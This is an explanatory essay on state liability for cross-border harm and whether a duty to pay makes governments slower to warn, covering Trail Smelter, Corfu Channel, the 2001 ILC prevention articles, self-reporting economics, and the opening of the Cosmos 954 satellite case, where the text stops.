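# Liability for cross-border harm and states' willingness to report dangerous incidents

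## When must a state pay for harm abroad, and when must it warn?

When a smelter, a reactor or a chemical plant in one country harms people in another, international law has to settle who pays for the damage and who warns the people in its path. A warning lets them shut a water intake or keep a ship in port, and payment covers some of the loss that no warning could have prevented. But a government that reports what escaped, when and from where gives its neighbours evidence for a claim, which they often could not have got otherwise. Legal texts call the country where the dangerous activity takes place the state of origin, and the country that suffers or is likely to suffer the harm the affected state. A notification is an official message from one to the other about an incident. The law on payment and notification starts from two old disputes, one over smoke in the Columbia River valley and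 one over mines off the coast of Albania.

### Trail Smelter: paying for smoke

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, a private firm, smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border with Washington State. It built two 409-foot stacks in 1925 and 1927 and raised its output. Its sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to roughly 10,000 in 1930, and the fumes drifted south through the valley onto American farms and timberland. The arbitrators who later heard the dispute recounted this history in their two awards, published together as *Trail smelter case* (1941) in the United Nations' reports of arbitral awards.

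J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the boundary, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its smoke had done damage, and paid farmers individually for about two years. In August 1928 local landowners formed a Citizens' Protective Association. Its articles forbade members to settle without the written consent of a majority of its directors, and the private settlements stopped. By then the two governments had referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing US–Canadian body for boundary questions. In 1931 the commission valued all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. Canada accepted that figure in a convention of April 1935 and paid in November. The convention also set up a tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman to decide whether damage had continued, how much it was worth, and how the smelter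 should operate in future.

In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000, plus 6 per cent interest, for damage from January 1932 to October 1937. Of this, $16,000 was for timberland and the rest for other land. The United States had asked for much more. The tribunal found no proof of injury to livestock (beyond the lost grazing, which it had already counted) or to property in the town of Northport. It thought the claim for lost business too remote, and it read the convention as excluding the cost of the American government's investigations. Damage was hard to prove throughout. Neither government had surveyed the timber as it stood in January 1932, so the tribunal relied on a 1927–28 survey by a witness for Canada.

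The final award, in 1941, found no new damage since October 1937. It also stated the rule lawyers remember the case for, that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory. The tribunal limited the rule to cases "of serious consequence" in which the injured side establishes the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". It then held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct.

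The tribunal also set operating rules for the smelter, which had to keep automatic sulphur dioxide recorders, obey hourly emission limits that varied with wind and turbulence, and send both governments a monthly summary of its sulphur output. If the recorder at Columbia Gardens, between Trail and the border, showed 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, with an unfavourable wind, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour or, in bad turbulence, shut down. The United States had proposed that a fixed sum should be due whenever the readings passed a certain level. The tribunal refused because it thought this would restrict the smelter too much, so high readings did not automatically trigger payment. Compensation would still be due for future damage, even if the smelter had followed every instruction, but only once the two governments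 had agreed on how to handle claims.

The Trail Smelter award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution and took its rule largely from US Supreme Court decisions in suits brought by American states. Canada had accepted responsibility in the convention and never disputed the general principle. The case therefore shows that two friendly governments could arrange compensation, but it is weak evidence that a court could make an unwilling government pay. Relations were friendly enough that in 1950 the United States returned $8,828.19 of unused compensation, according to EBSCO's reference article on the case.

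### Corfu Channel: a duty to warn, and how to prove its breach

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian territorial waters in the Corfu Channel. According to Britain, 44 people died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same waters. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible for the explosions, although nobody could show that it had laid the mines.

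Britain barely pressed the claim that Albania had laid the mines itself, since Albania had no navy. It argued harder that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and it produced a former Yugoslav naval officer who had seen mines being loaded at Sibenik. The judges found the evidence insufficient for so serious a charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

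On this point the Court took a middle course that still governs such disputes. A state does not necessarily know of everything that happens on its territory, so control of the territory does not in itself make the state responsible or shift the burden of proof. Other states may still ask it for an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because the state's exclusive control prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim may have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

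Some of the evidence that met this standard was geographical. The Court's naval experts calculated that the minelayers needed between two and two and a half hours and must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. To test what a lookout could have noticed, they ran a blacked-out motor ship past St George's Monastery on a moonless night. Observers there heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The rest of the evidence came from Albania's behaviour. Its forces had watched the channel closely enough to fire towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the minesweeping, its government sent the United Nations an angry telegram about the British ships but did not mention the minefield. In a second telegram, it again accused Britain but did not object to the laying of mines in Albanian waters. Greece immediately appointed a commission to inquire into the disaster, while Albania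 held no inquiry. The judges took Albania's failure to notify anyone of the mines, even after 13 November, as a further sign that it had known about them.

That last inference matters for any government that thinks silence is safe. In Corfu Channel, Albania breached its duty by failing to give notice. That failure later also served as evidence that Albania knew of the danger, and without that knowledge there would have been no breach.

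Albania had a duty to notify shipping in general of the minefield and to warn the approaching warships. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) quotes the judges' grounds for this duty: basic considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other states' rights. None of these depends on a treaty. The word "knowingly" limits the duty to dangers the state knows about, since it cannot warn of others. Albania also had time to warn the ships. The judges noted that almost two hours passed between the Albanian lookouts' report of the ships and the first explosion.

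The International Court of Justice found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to its summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Judge Krylov, the Soviet member, dissented and objected to condemning a state on probabilities. The judges held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the mines without Albania's consent, an operation Britain had defended partly as a way of securing evidence. An affected state may therefore draw inferences from outside, but it may not enter another state's territory without consent to collect evidence. In December 1949 the Court fixed compensation at £843,947. Albania did not pay, and the two governments settled only in 1992, for $2 million.

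### Breach, risk and private wrongs

Lawyers distinguish between the grounds on which somebody may have to pay, and much confusion in this field comes from mixing them up.

The standard statement of the rules on state responsibility is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation for the injury it caused. Albania's failure to warn is an example of such an act.

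International liability is a duty to pay for harm even when the state broke no obligation. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, however carefully the state built and flew it. States have seldom accepted this kind of liability themselves.

Civil liability falls on a company or a person under national law, and victims usually pursue it in national courts. For example, the owner of a tanker that spills oil owes compensation under rules that a treaty has harmonised. The Trail company's early payments to Washington farmers were similar in that the company itself paid the people it had harmed, although no court had ordered it to.

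A private company's act is not in itself the act of the state where the company operates. Under the Commission's rules on attribution, a state answers for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It also answers for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. A chemical manufacturer does not become a state organ by being licensed, taxed or registered in that state. The limit is reasonable, since without it every state would be liable for harm done by any business on its territory. But companies run most hazardous plants, so the rule leaves a gap in state liability for accidents at those plants.

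A state is not responsible for a company's accident itself, but its duty of due diligence makes it responsible for failing to take proper care to license, inspect, regulate and intervene. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, a note on the work he led for the International Law Commission from 1997, describes this as an obligation of conduct. The state must act in proportion to the risk, but it does not guarantee the result. If it has taken such care and harm still occurs, it has not breached its obligation.

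In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. As Pemmaraju summarises it, a sponsoring state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage its contractor causes, and does not have to make up what the contractor fails to pay. If the state did fall short, the claimant must still prove that the failure caused the damage. The chamber recognised that these rules would leave some victims with nothing and suggested a trust fund to cover the gap.

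How much care a state must take depends on the country as well as the risk. Commission members debated standards ranging from "good government" to vigilance in keeping with a state's level of development, although even a poor state must have working laws and some means of monitoring. Developing countries asked how they could answer for risks that only a foreign parent company understood. At Bhopal, in India, for example, the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant whose gas caused the disaster. In 1989 Julio Barboza, Pemmaraju's predecessor, proposed to bind the state of origin only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. A later draft presumed such knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, which did not satisfy the developing countries. Warnings raise the same difficulty, because a ministry can pass on only what the operator tells it or what its own inspectors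 find.

### The 2001 prevention articles

The Commission treats the duty to warn most fully in nineteen articles on preventing cross-border harm, which the Centre for International Law reproduces in *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". This risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster, so the articles cover even a well-run reactor. The two states need not share a border.

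The phrase "physical consequences" restricts the articles most. It clearly covers smoke, water and radiation, but it does not obviously cover harm caused by data sent across a border, at least until something breaks or somebody is hurt. Pemmaraju reports, with sympathy, the legal scholar Akiko Takano's view that the duties of care in environmental law could be adapted to cyberattacks. Adapting them this way would extend the articles beyond their text.

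The state of origin must require its authorisation before any activity within the scope begins (Article 6), and must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad (Article 7). If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, it must give the other state timely notification, along with the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding (Article 8). The two states must consult if either asks. A state that suspects a hazard in another state and has not been notified can request notification, giving its reasons in writing. The state of origin must then either comply or explain in writing why it need not (Article 11).

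In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) said that a state that may be affected has a right to take part in managing the risk, but expressly denied it a veto. If talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, provided that it takes the other state's interests into account.

While the activity runs, the states must keep exchanging information relevant to prevention (Article 12). Under Article 14 the state of origin may withhold data vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and information concerning intellectual property, but it must cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can in the circumstances. The state of origin initially decides what is vital, and the article provides no procedure for checking that decision. The closest thing to a check is in Article 19, which lets either side require an impartial fact-finding commission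 if a dispute has lasted six months without agreement on how to settle it. The parties must consider the commission's report in good faith but are not bound by it.

Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify states likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means" at its disposal, and to give them all relevant and available information. Under this wording, the duty applies even if no one has established fault and no harm has crossed the border. The state has this duty even when a private company runs the plant, which is one reason Article 5 requires suitable monitoring mechanisms. The Commission did not define "emergency", and the wording does not settle whether the exception for secrets applies during one.

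The Commission also gave no protection to the state that sends a notification. Nothing in the nineteen articles stops an affected state from using a notification as evidence, or provides that sending one is not an admission of fault. Article 18 preserves states' other obligations under treaties and customary law, and so preserves the affected state's claims too. The only protection available to a worried government is its right under Article 14 to withhold some information, which is the worst kind for people downwind because they may need that information.

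The articles were drafted as a treaty but never became one. The General Assembly "took note" of them, and a United Nations page of July 2015, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no instrument based on them. The text itself is not binding, but some of its content binds states as customary law, which arises from general practice accepted as obligatory. Pemmaraju considers that court decisions have confirmed the main components: due diligence, authorisation based on an assessment, and the duty to inform and consult. He has an interest in the success of his own project, but the Court's judgments support him on assessment, and on notification and consultation once an assessment confirms a significant risk. For emergencies, Corfu Channel is the better authority because it does not depend on the articles.

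The rules on prevention do not cover payment because states could not agree on it. When the Commission took up the subject in 1978, it included payment. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, wanted states to negotiate their own arrangements, and under his outline a failure to inform or consult would not in itself have given anyone a right of action. Barboza, his successor, dropped that immunity. He also proposed making states strictly liable for harm, but this drew the objection that the activities were lawful. He later proposed a compromise that would have made the state liable only for its lapses in diligence and the operator liable for the damage. In 1992 the Commission separated prevention from compensation to make progress, and in 1997 a working group recommended finishing prevention first. A majority of governments still wanted rules on liability, but others, including Britain,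 Japan and the Czech Republic, preferred to abandon them. In 2006 the Commission produced non-binding principles on allocating loss, under which payment would come mainly from the operator.

In its commentary, the Commission justifies dealing with prevention first on the more principled ground that compensation often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. That is true, but it does not explain why the rules on compensation had to wait. The Commission also makes clear that, even without those rules, a state that fails in its duties of prevention may incur state responsibility, although the hazardous activity itself remains lawful.

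### How the Court has applied the rules

The International Court of Justice has since dealt with cross-border harm several times and has awarded little or no money. In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills and a port terminal on the river between them without first going through the joint commission created by a 1975 treaty. The Court agreed that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate. It also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. But it found no breach of the duties to protect the river itself, so it gave Argentina a declaration and no money, and the mill that was already running continued to operate.

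The 2015 judgment in the joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua followed the same pattern on prevention. Costa Rica breached its duty by building a road along the San Juan River without assessing the effects on Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the river without notifying Costa Rica, but this was not a breach because the dredging carried no risk of significant harm and so triggered no duty to assess or notify. Neither country proved that the other's works had caused it significant harm. The remedy for the missing assessment was again only a declaration that Costa Rica had breached its duty.

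Money did change hands on another count. Nicaragua had sent soldiers and dug channels on land that the Court held to be Costa Rican. In its compensation judgment of 2 February 2018, its first for environmental damage, the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay $378,890.59:

| Head of compensation | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost or impaired environmental goods and services | 120,000.00 |
| Restoration of the wetland | 2,708.39 |
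| Costs and expenses that Costa Rica incurred | 236,032.16 |
| Interest on those costs | 20,150.04 |

Costa Rica had asked for about $2.8 million under the first head alone. The judges followed Trail Smelter in holding that uncertainty about the exact extent of damage does not rule out an award. They were more generous than the Trail tribunal about the costs of investigating damage, and allowed some of Costa Rica's spending on monitoring. The case is a poor guide to what a state would owe for carelessness, because Nicaragua paid for what its own organs had done on Costa Rican soil. Nobody had to argue about attribution, or about whether Nicaragua had supervised a private operator well enough.

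In its unanimous but non-binding advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers greenhouse gas emissions. It described the standard of due diligence as stringent. What the duty requires varies with a state's capabilities and current scientific knowledge, and includes assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. A state breaches the duty by failing to take adequate care, not by emitting as such, and this can include failing to regulate private companies under its jurisdiction.

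According to the Court, an affected state can establish that another state failed in its diligence without proving any particular damage, but to obtain compensation it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The judges thought this test flexible enough for climate harm, which involves deciding whether climate change caused an event and how far a given state's conduct contributed. They left those questions to individual cases. In most accidents the physical chain of causation is shorter, but the link between a regulator's lapse and the injury can be just as hard to show, because the records of inspections, licences and ignored complaints are all held in the state of origin.

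Suppose a private chemical plant explodes and sends a toxic cloud over a border. If the government failed to inspect the plant, it is in breach whether or not it sends a warning. A warning may help to prove that failure, but silence would be a second breach. If the government inspected properly but kept quiet for two days, its silence is a breach, and it owes reparation only for the harm that a prompt warning would have prevented. Either claim also needs a court with jurisdiction, and no state has to appear before the International Court of Justice unless it has consented in some form. If the government inspected properly and warned at once, it owes the victims nothing under general international law. They can sue the company, but they bear the loss themselves if no court will hear them or the company can't pay.

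## Why might a duty to pay make a state slower to warn?

Suppose the government neglected its inspections of the chemical plant, and officials learn of the leak at night, before anyone across the border has noticed it. A warning would let people there get indoors, reducing both injuries and the compensation the state would owe. But it would also let the injured know whom to sue. A duty to pay can therefore speed up the warning or slow it down, and simple arithmetic shows when each happens.

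### The arithmetic of warning

Let p be the chance that the victims prove their case if the government stays silent, and q the chance that they prove it if the government warns. Normally q is higher, because a warning names the substance, the place and the hour. If the state owes the same share of proven harm in both cases, warning is cheaper only when

q × (harm after a warning) < p × (harm after silence)

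Suppose the leak does harm worth 100 if the government warns and 300 if it does not, and the state must pay half of whatever harm the victims prove. If the chance of having to pay after a warning, q, is 0.9, warning costs the state 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average. If the chance of having to pay after staying silent, p, is only 0.1, silence costs 0.1 × 150 = 15. A government that considered only its expected payment would stay silent, and its neighbours would suffer three times the harm. Warning is cheaper only if p is above 0.3.

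The break-even point depends on how much harm the warning prevents. If a warning cut the harm from 300 to 20, warning would be cheaper than staying silent at any p above 0.06. If it cut the harm only to 250, p would have to exceed 0.75. So the temptation to stay silent is weakest where a warning would prevent the most harm, provided that officials realise how much it would prevent.

The share payable has no effect on the break-even point because it multiplies both sides. It does affect how much the government gains or loses by keeping quiet, as these expected costs show:

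| Share of proven harm payable | Warning | Silence, p = 0.1 | Silence, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Half | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| All | 90 | 30 | 150 |

Silence costs less than warning in every row when p is 0.1, and more in every row when p is 0.5. The gap is ten times as wide in the last row as in the first, which matters because a government also weighs other gains and losses. If p is 0.1 and a warning would bring foreign help worth 20, a government that owed a tenth of the harm would warn, because silence would save it only 6. If it owed half, it would stay silent, because silence would save it 30. If p is 0.5 and a warning would cost 20 in lost exports, a government that owed half would warn, because silence would add 30 to what it pays. If it owed a tenth, it would stay silent, because silence would add only 6. Cutting liability would therefore bring more warnings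 of leaks that are easy to hide and fewer of leaks that are easy to trace.

At p = 0.1, either a penalty for concealment or a discount for candour can make silence and warning equally costly to the state. The penalty has to be large because the state pays it only when the victims prove their case. With a one-in-ten chance of proof, closing a gap of 30 takes a penalty of 300, so that silence costs 0.1 × (150 + 300) = 45. The state would then pay 450 for harm of 300, which is more than the full reparation that the law of state responsibility provides for. The penalty also assumes that proof of the harm would prove the concealment, but in the Corfu Channel case the judges needed a naval experiment to establish what Albania knew.

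A two-thirds discount for prompt warning cuts the cost of warning from 45 to 15. Victims might resent the discount, but they would be much better off than if the state said nothing. On average they would bear 85 of a loss of 100 after a warning, compared with 285 of a loss of 300 after silence.

### What a warning reveals under each rule

Under strict liability, the injured have to prove only where the harm came from and how large it was. An honest warning provides most of the proof of where it came from, which is why q in the example was as high as 0.9. But carelessness doesn't affect the claim, so the government gains nothing in court by hiding a corroded valve or a skipped inspection.

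Under a fault-based rule, such as the duty of due diligence, the injured must also prove carelessness. A bare warning that chlorine has been escaping since two in the morning does little to help them prove it. If the warning left them with a 0.4 chance of winning, the break-even point would fall from 0.3 to about 0.13. A fuller message that explained why the chlorine escaped would raise that chance again. A state therefore risks less liability by sending only the alarm than by also explaining the cause. This is tolerable when people only need to get indoors, but less so when doctors or engineers need to know what went wrong.

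Under this rule, a government that inspected the plant properly is better off warning. It owes nothing if it warns. If it stays silent, it owes only for the 200 of harm that its silence added, which is an expected payment of 10 when p = 0.1 and half is payable. Governments that were careless, or fear they were, are the ones tempted to stay silent. On the first night, a minister may well not know whether his government was careless.

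### The economics of self-reporting

Economists have studied the same choice among polluters and other offenders. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) treats self-reporting as one extension of a general theory of how to punish offenders whom the authorities only sometimes catch.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the central model. An authority examines people at random, with probability p, and anyone it finds to have done harm pays a sanction s. Offenders who report themselves first pay a smaller sum r and are not examined. A rational offender will report if r is no more than p × s. With a fine of 1,000 and a one-in-five chance of detection, r must be 200 or less. Setting r at exactly 200 deters harm as much as before, because offenders already expected to pay 200 on average, and the authority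 saves the cost of examining those who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they exchange an uncertain fine for a certain payment.

The discount is s × (1 − p), or 800 in this case, so it should be large when the authorities have little evidence and shrink as they gather more. The two-thirds discount for the leaking plant works the same way. It does not weaken the government's reason to prevent leaks, because a government that planned to keep quiet already expected to pay 15.

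Damages between states have no equivalent of the lower sanction that Kaplow and Shavell propose for those who report their own violations. A government that admits everything owes as much as one that loses after contesting every fact, so it benefits from candour only if reporting reduces the harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention that reduction only in a footnote, which says that identifying a toxic spill early may make its effects easier to limit.

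*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) focuses on cleanup after the harm. Firms that don't report clean up only if the authority catches them, while firms that report always clean up to the efficient extent. The government can also threaten non-reporting firms with stiffer penalties at no cost to itself, so it needs fewer inspections to achieve the same deterrence.

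The formal model closest to the problem of warning is in *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009). In it, a disclosed emission does less damage than a secret one, for instance because people stop drinking the water. Firms pay a tax on the emissions they report and a penalty on any others that an audit uncovers. Raising the tax makes firms pollute less but also report a smaller share of their emissions. The best tax falls as disclosure becomes more valuable, and it is zero if full disclosure removes all the damage. If disclosure does no direct good, the regulator should set the tax so high that nobody reports, and rely on fines. By this reasoning, the charge for harm that a state has warned of should be lowest for hazards where a warning prevents the most damage.

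Self-reporting doesn't always save money. Arun Malik (1993) assumed that penalties are costly to collect and that inspectors make mistakes in both directions. *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2007) summarises his result as showing that self-reporting then need not lower the cost of regulation, because the authority has to collect from everybody who confesses. Kaplow and Shavell, working independently, reach a similar condition. When the chance of examination is one in ten, confessions save money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as collecting a payment.

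Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes that examinations are accurate, but self-reporting has a greater relative advantage when they are not. The more important assumptions are that the authority announces its terms and keeps to them, and that offenders know what they did and how likely they are to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell accept that many people stay silent in practice because the discount for reporting is too small, they misjudge the risk, or they know that detection is unlikely in their own case. They add that a firm may not even know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, note that fear of having the findings used against them deters firms from auditing themselves. A government with the same fear could leave a river unmonitored and so have nothing to report.

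Offenders may also wait if they expect to learn more about their chance of being caught after the offence, as Feess and Walzl assume in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that foreign instruments will detect the chlorine by morning. If they do, p rises to 0.9; if not, it falls to 0.1. On average p is 0.3, so warning at once and staying silent for good both cost 45. If the government waits until morning and the instruments have found the cloud, it warns late, when the harm has reached 200, and expects to pay 90. If they have not, it stays silent and expects to pay 15. Waiting costs about 34 on average, less than either alternative. Liability can thus lead a government to delay its decision. In this example it warns only if the instruments find the cloud, and by then a warning may be little better than none for people downwind.

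### How liability can bring a warning forward

Critics can accept the arithmetic behind this argument and still deny that liability is the problem. Without liability, a state would owe no damages for staying silent, so any loss of trade or reputation from disclosure would be enough to keep it quiet. Liability gives it at least some financial reason to disclose.

A duty to pay also makes delay more expensive as the harm grows. If the cloud in the example reached a city and the harm from silence rose from 300 to 900, the break-even point would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. A government that was right to gamble on silence at first could then be wrong to continue.

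Much cross-border harm is easy to trace. Farmers south of the Trail smelter knew where the smoke came from without being told. When a state is as likely to have to pay if it stays silent as if it warns, a warning lowers its expected payment whenever it reduces the harm. Judges can make a silent state more likely to have to pay, as they did in Corfu Channel by treating Albania's silence as evidence against it. Reporters and members of the public can do the same by exposing incidents. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet access and a free press to shorter delays in reporting disease outbreaks, although countries with a free press may also have governments that are more open in other ways.

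The model starts with the leak, so it leaves out liability's effect before an accident. A government that expects to pay has more reason to send inspectors, and inspections can prevent leaks that would otherwise require a warning.

This reply is persuasive when the source is a lone smelter in a valley or when the neighbours can measure the cloud. It is weaker when nobody tests for the substance or when forty factories line the river, because p, the chance that the harm is traced to its source, may stay low for weeks. Higher damages then only increase the advantage of staying silent.

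### Why a government is not a firm

The economic models assume an offender who decides alone, pays personally and faces an authority with the power to collect. A firm comes close to this, but a government doesn't. Albania, for example, long delayed settling the Corfu Channel award. Weak enforcement has the same effect as reducing the share of the damage a state must pay. If a state expects to pay only one award in ten, its expected damages fall to a tenth whether it warns or not, so the break-even point doesn't change. Liability then has less influence in either direction, and the decision depends mainly on motives such as trade and reputation.

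Leaders give damages even less weight because the treasury pays them, perhaps under a later government, while disclosing an incident embarrasses the leaders that same week. A minister who gives damages little weight may hide an incident that would be cheaper for the country to report, or report one that would be cheaper to hide.

A warning may also have to pass through more than one ministry, since the one that detects the leak is seldom the one that would answer a claim. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories about what holds up reports of disease. Half named lack of staff as a high-impact barrier. About 43 per cent named staff's fear of punishment or blame, 41 per cent fear of media exposure, 38 per cent difficulty in coordinating with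 other agencies, and 36 per cent fear of economic damage. One interviewee described a province that blocked a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because it would have made trouble for the head of the provincial hospital.

The sample was small and self-selected, and the survey recorded opinions about delay rather than measuring it. It had no question about compensation claims from abroad, so it cannot show that such claims do not matter. But it does show that many other obstacles can delay a warning before anyone seeks legal advice.

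### Telling liability from other motives

Governments concealed outbreaks long before anyone proposed to charge them for the damage. From 1951, international rules required states to tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of any cholera, yellow fever or plague. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, some did not, often because they feared an overreaction that would hurt travel and trade. The fear was reasonable. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during the SARS epidemic of 2003. *Concealing Disease*, a study of how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that unwillingness to report causes delay, as does weak surveillance.

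A delay in reporting an accident is therefore poor evidence that liability caused the delay, even if large claims were possible. The delay may not reflect any motive at all. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* found that reports of bird flu in Europe came later around national holidays, on certain days of the week and when many outbreaks were being notified at once. Before looking for a motive, an investigator needs to know how long the same office takes to file a routine report.

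In a single incident, the best evidence that fear of liability delayed a warning would be documents from the hours before it was sent, such as legal advice about compensation or a draft with the cause of the leak struck out. An investigator could also compare what the government told different audiences. A government that feared claims could safely warn its own citizens, unless they could sue too, and could give its neighbours safety advice that left out the source. A government that feared for its exports would play down the severity and might well confide in foreign officials who promised discretion. A secretive or embarrassed government would withhold the warning from its own public as well. Another useful test would be to offer the government a without-prejudice clause, which states that a message is not an admission and does not affect legal claims. If the government sent the message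 as soon as it had the clause, fear of liability had probably delayed it, since the clause does not protect tourism or a minister's reputation.

To test whether a duty to pay slows warnings across many incidents, a researcher would need a date when the consequences of reporting changed and a comparison group that the change did not affect. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) had both, but for consequences other than liability. It used meningitis reports from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination of pilgrims, and countries that reported meningitis risked having their pilgrims singled out. In 1996, an international scheme began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic.

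After the first change, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After the second, it rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, which neither change concerned, showed no similar shifts. When the researchers used measles as a control, the fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only marginally significant, while the rise persisted. The World Health Organization also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis alongside the vaccine scheme. The researchers warn that a study of this kind cannot prove causation.

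Laxminarayan and colleagues' most useful finding for the question of liability is that reporting fell much less after 1988 in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of the disease, than it did elsewhere. They explain that nobody would have believed these countries if they had claimed to have no cases. The model predicts this smaller fall when p is high.

A study of liability would have to separate incidents by how easily the harm can be traced. If the model is right, a new duty to pay should delay warnings of harm that is hard to trace and speed up warnings of harm that is easy to trace. A study that combined the two groups might find no effect, even if liability mattered a great deal in both. It would also miss the incidents that governments successfully hid, which are likely to be those where the harm was hardest to trace.

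## What happened when a treaty made the Soviet Union liable for a fallen satellite?

The clearest case of states accepting international liability is the *Convention on the international liability for damage caused by space objects* (1972). It makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, while fault matters only for collisions in space. Damage means death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. A state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A state is therefore liable even for damage from a private company's rocket launched from its territory, which general international law would not require.

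The Convention does not limit compensation. Article XII requires enough to restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. The claimant state has a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If the two governments have not settled within a year of the claim, either can require a claims commission, with one member from each side and a chairman they choose jointly. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to that; otherwise it is a recommendation they must consider in good faith.

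None of the treaty's articles requires a launching state to warn anyone that a satellite is falling. After the first serious accident, Sweden's foreign minister complained that no such obligation existed, according to the CIA memorandum *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978). A 1968 agreement on returning space objects did require notification, but by the country where the debris lands.

### Cosmos 954

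The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 to track American warships with a radar powered by a small nuclear reactor. At the end of such a satellite's mission, the reactor section was supposed to climb to an orbit 750 to 1,000 kilometres up and stay there for at least 250 years. *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) dates the satellite's first loss of orientation to 28 October. The Soviet news agency TASS later said that the satellite had suddenly lost pressure on 6 January 1978. After that date, it was plainly falling out of control.

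American officials had been watching the satellite for some time. CIA's *Status of Soviet RORSAT* (1977), dated 5 December, already recorded the belief that satellites of this type carried a reactor. On 12 January Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, summoned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for details. Time reported that he found the reply "somewhat reassuring". On 17 January he asked whether the uranium could explode, and Dobrynin insisted it could not.

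The next day the United States secretly told its NATO allies, including Canada, as well as Japan, Australia and New Zealand, according to *Cosmos 954*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast on American television on 25 January. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had known since at least the weekend before the crash that the satellite might land in his country, but the Soviet Union had told Canada nothing.

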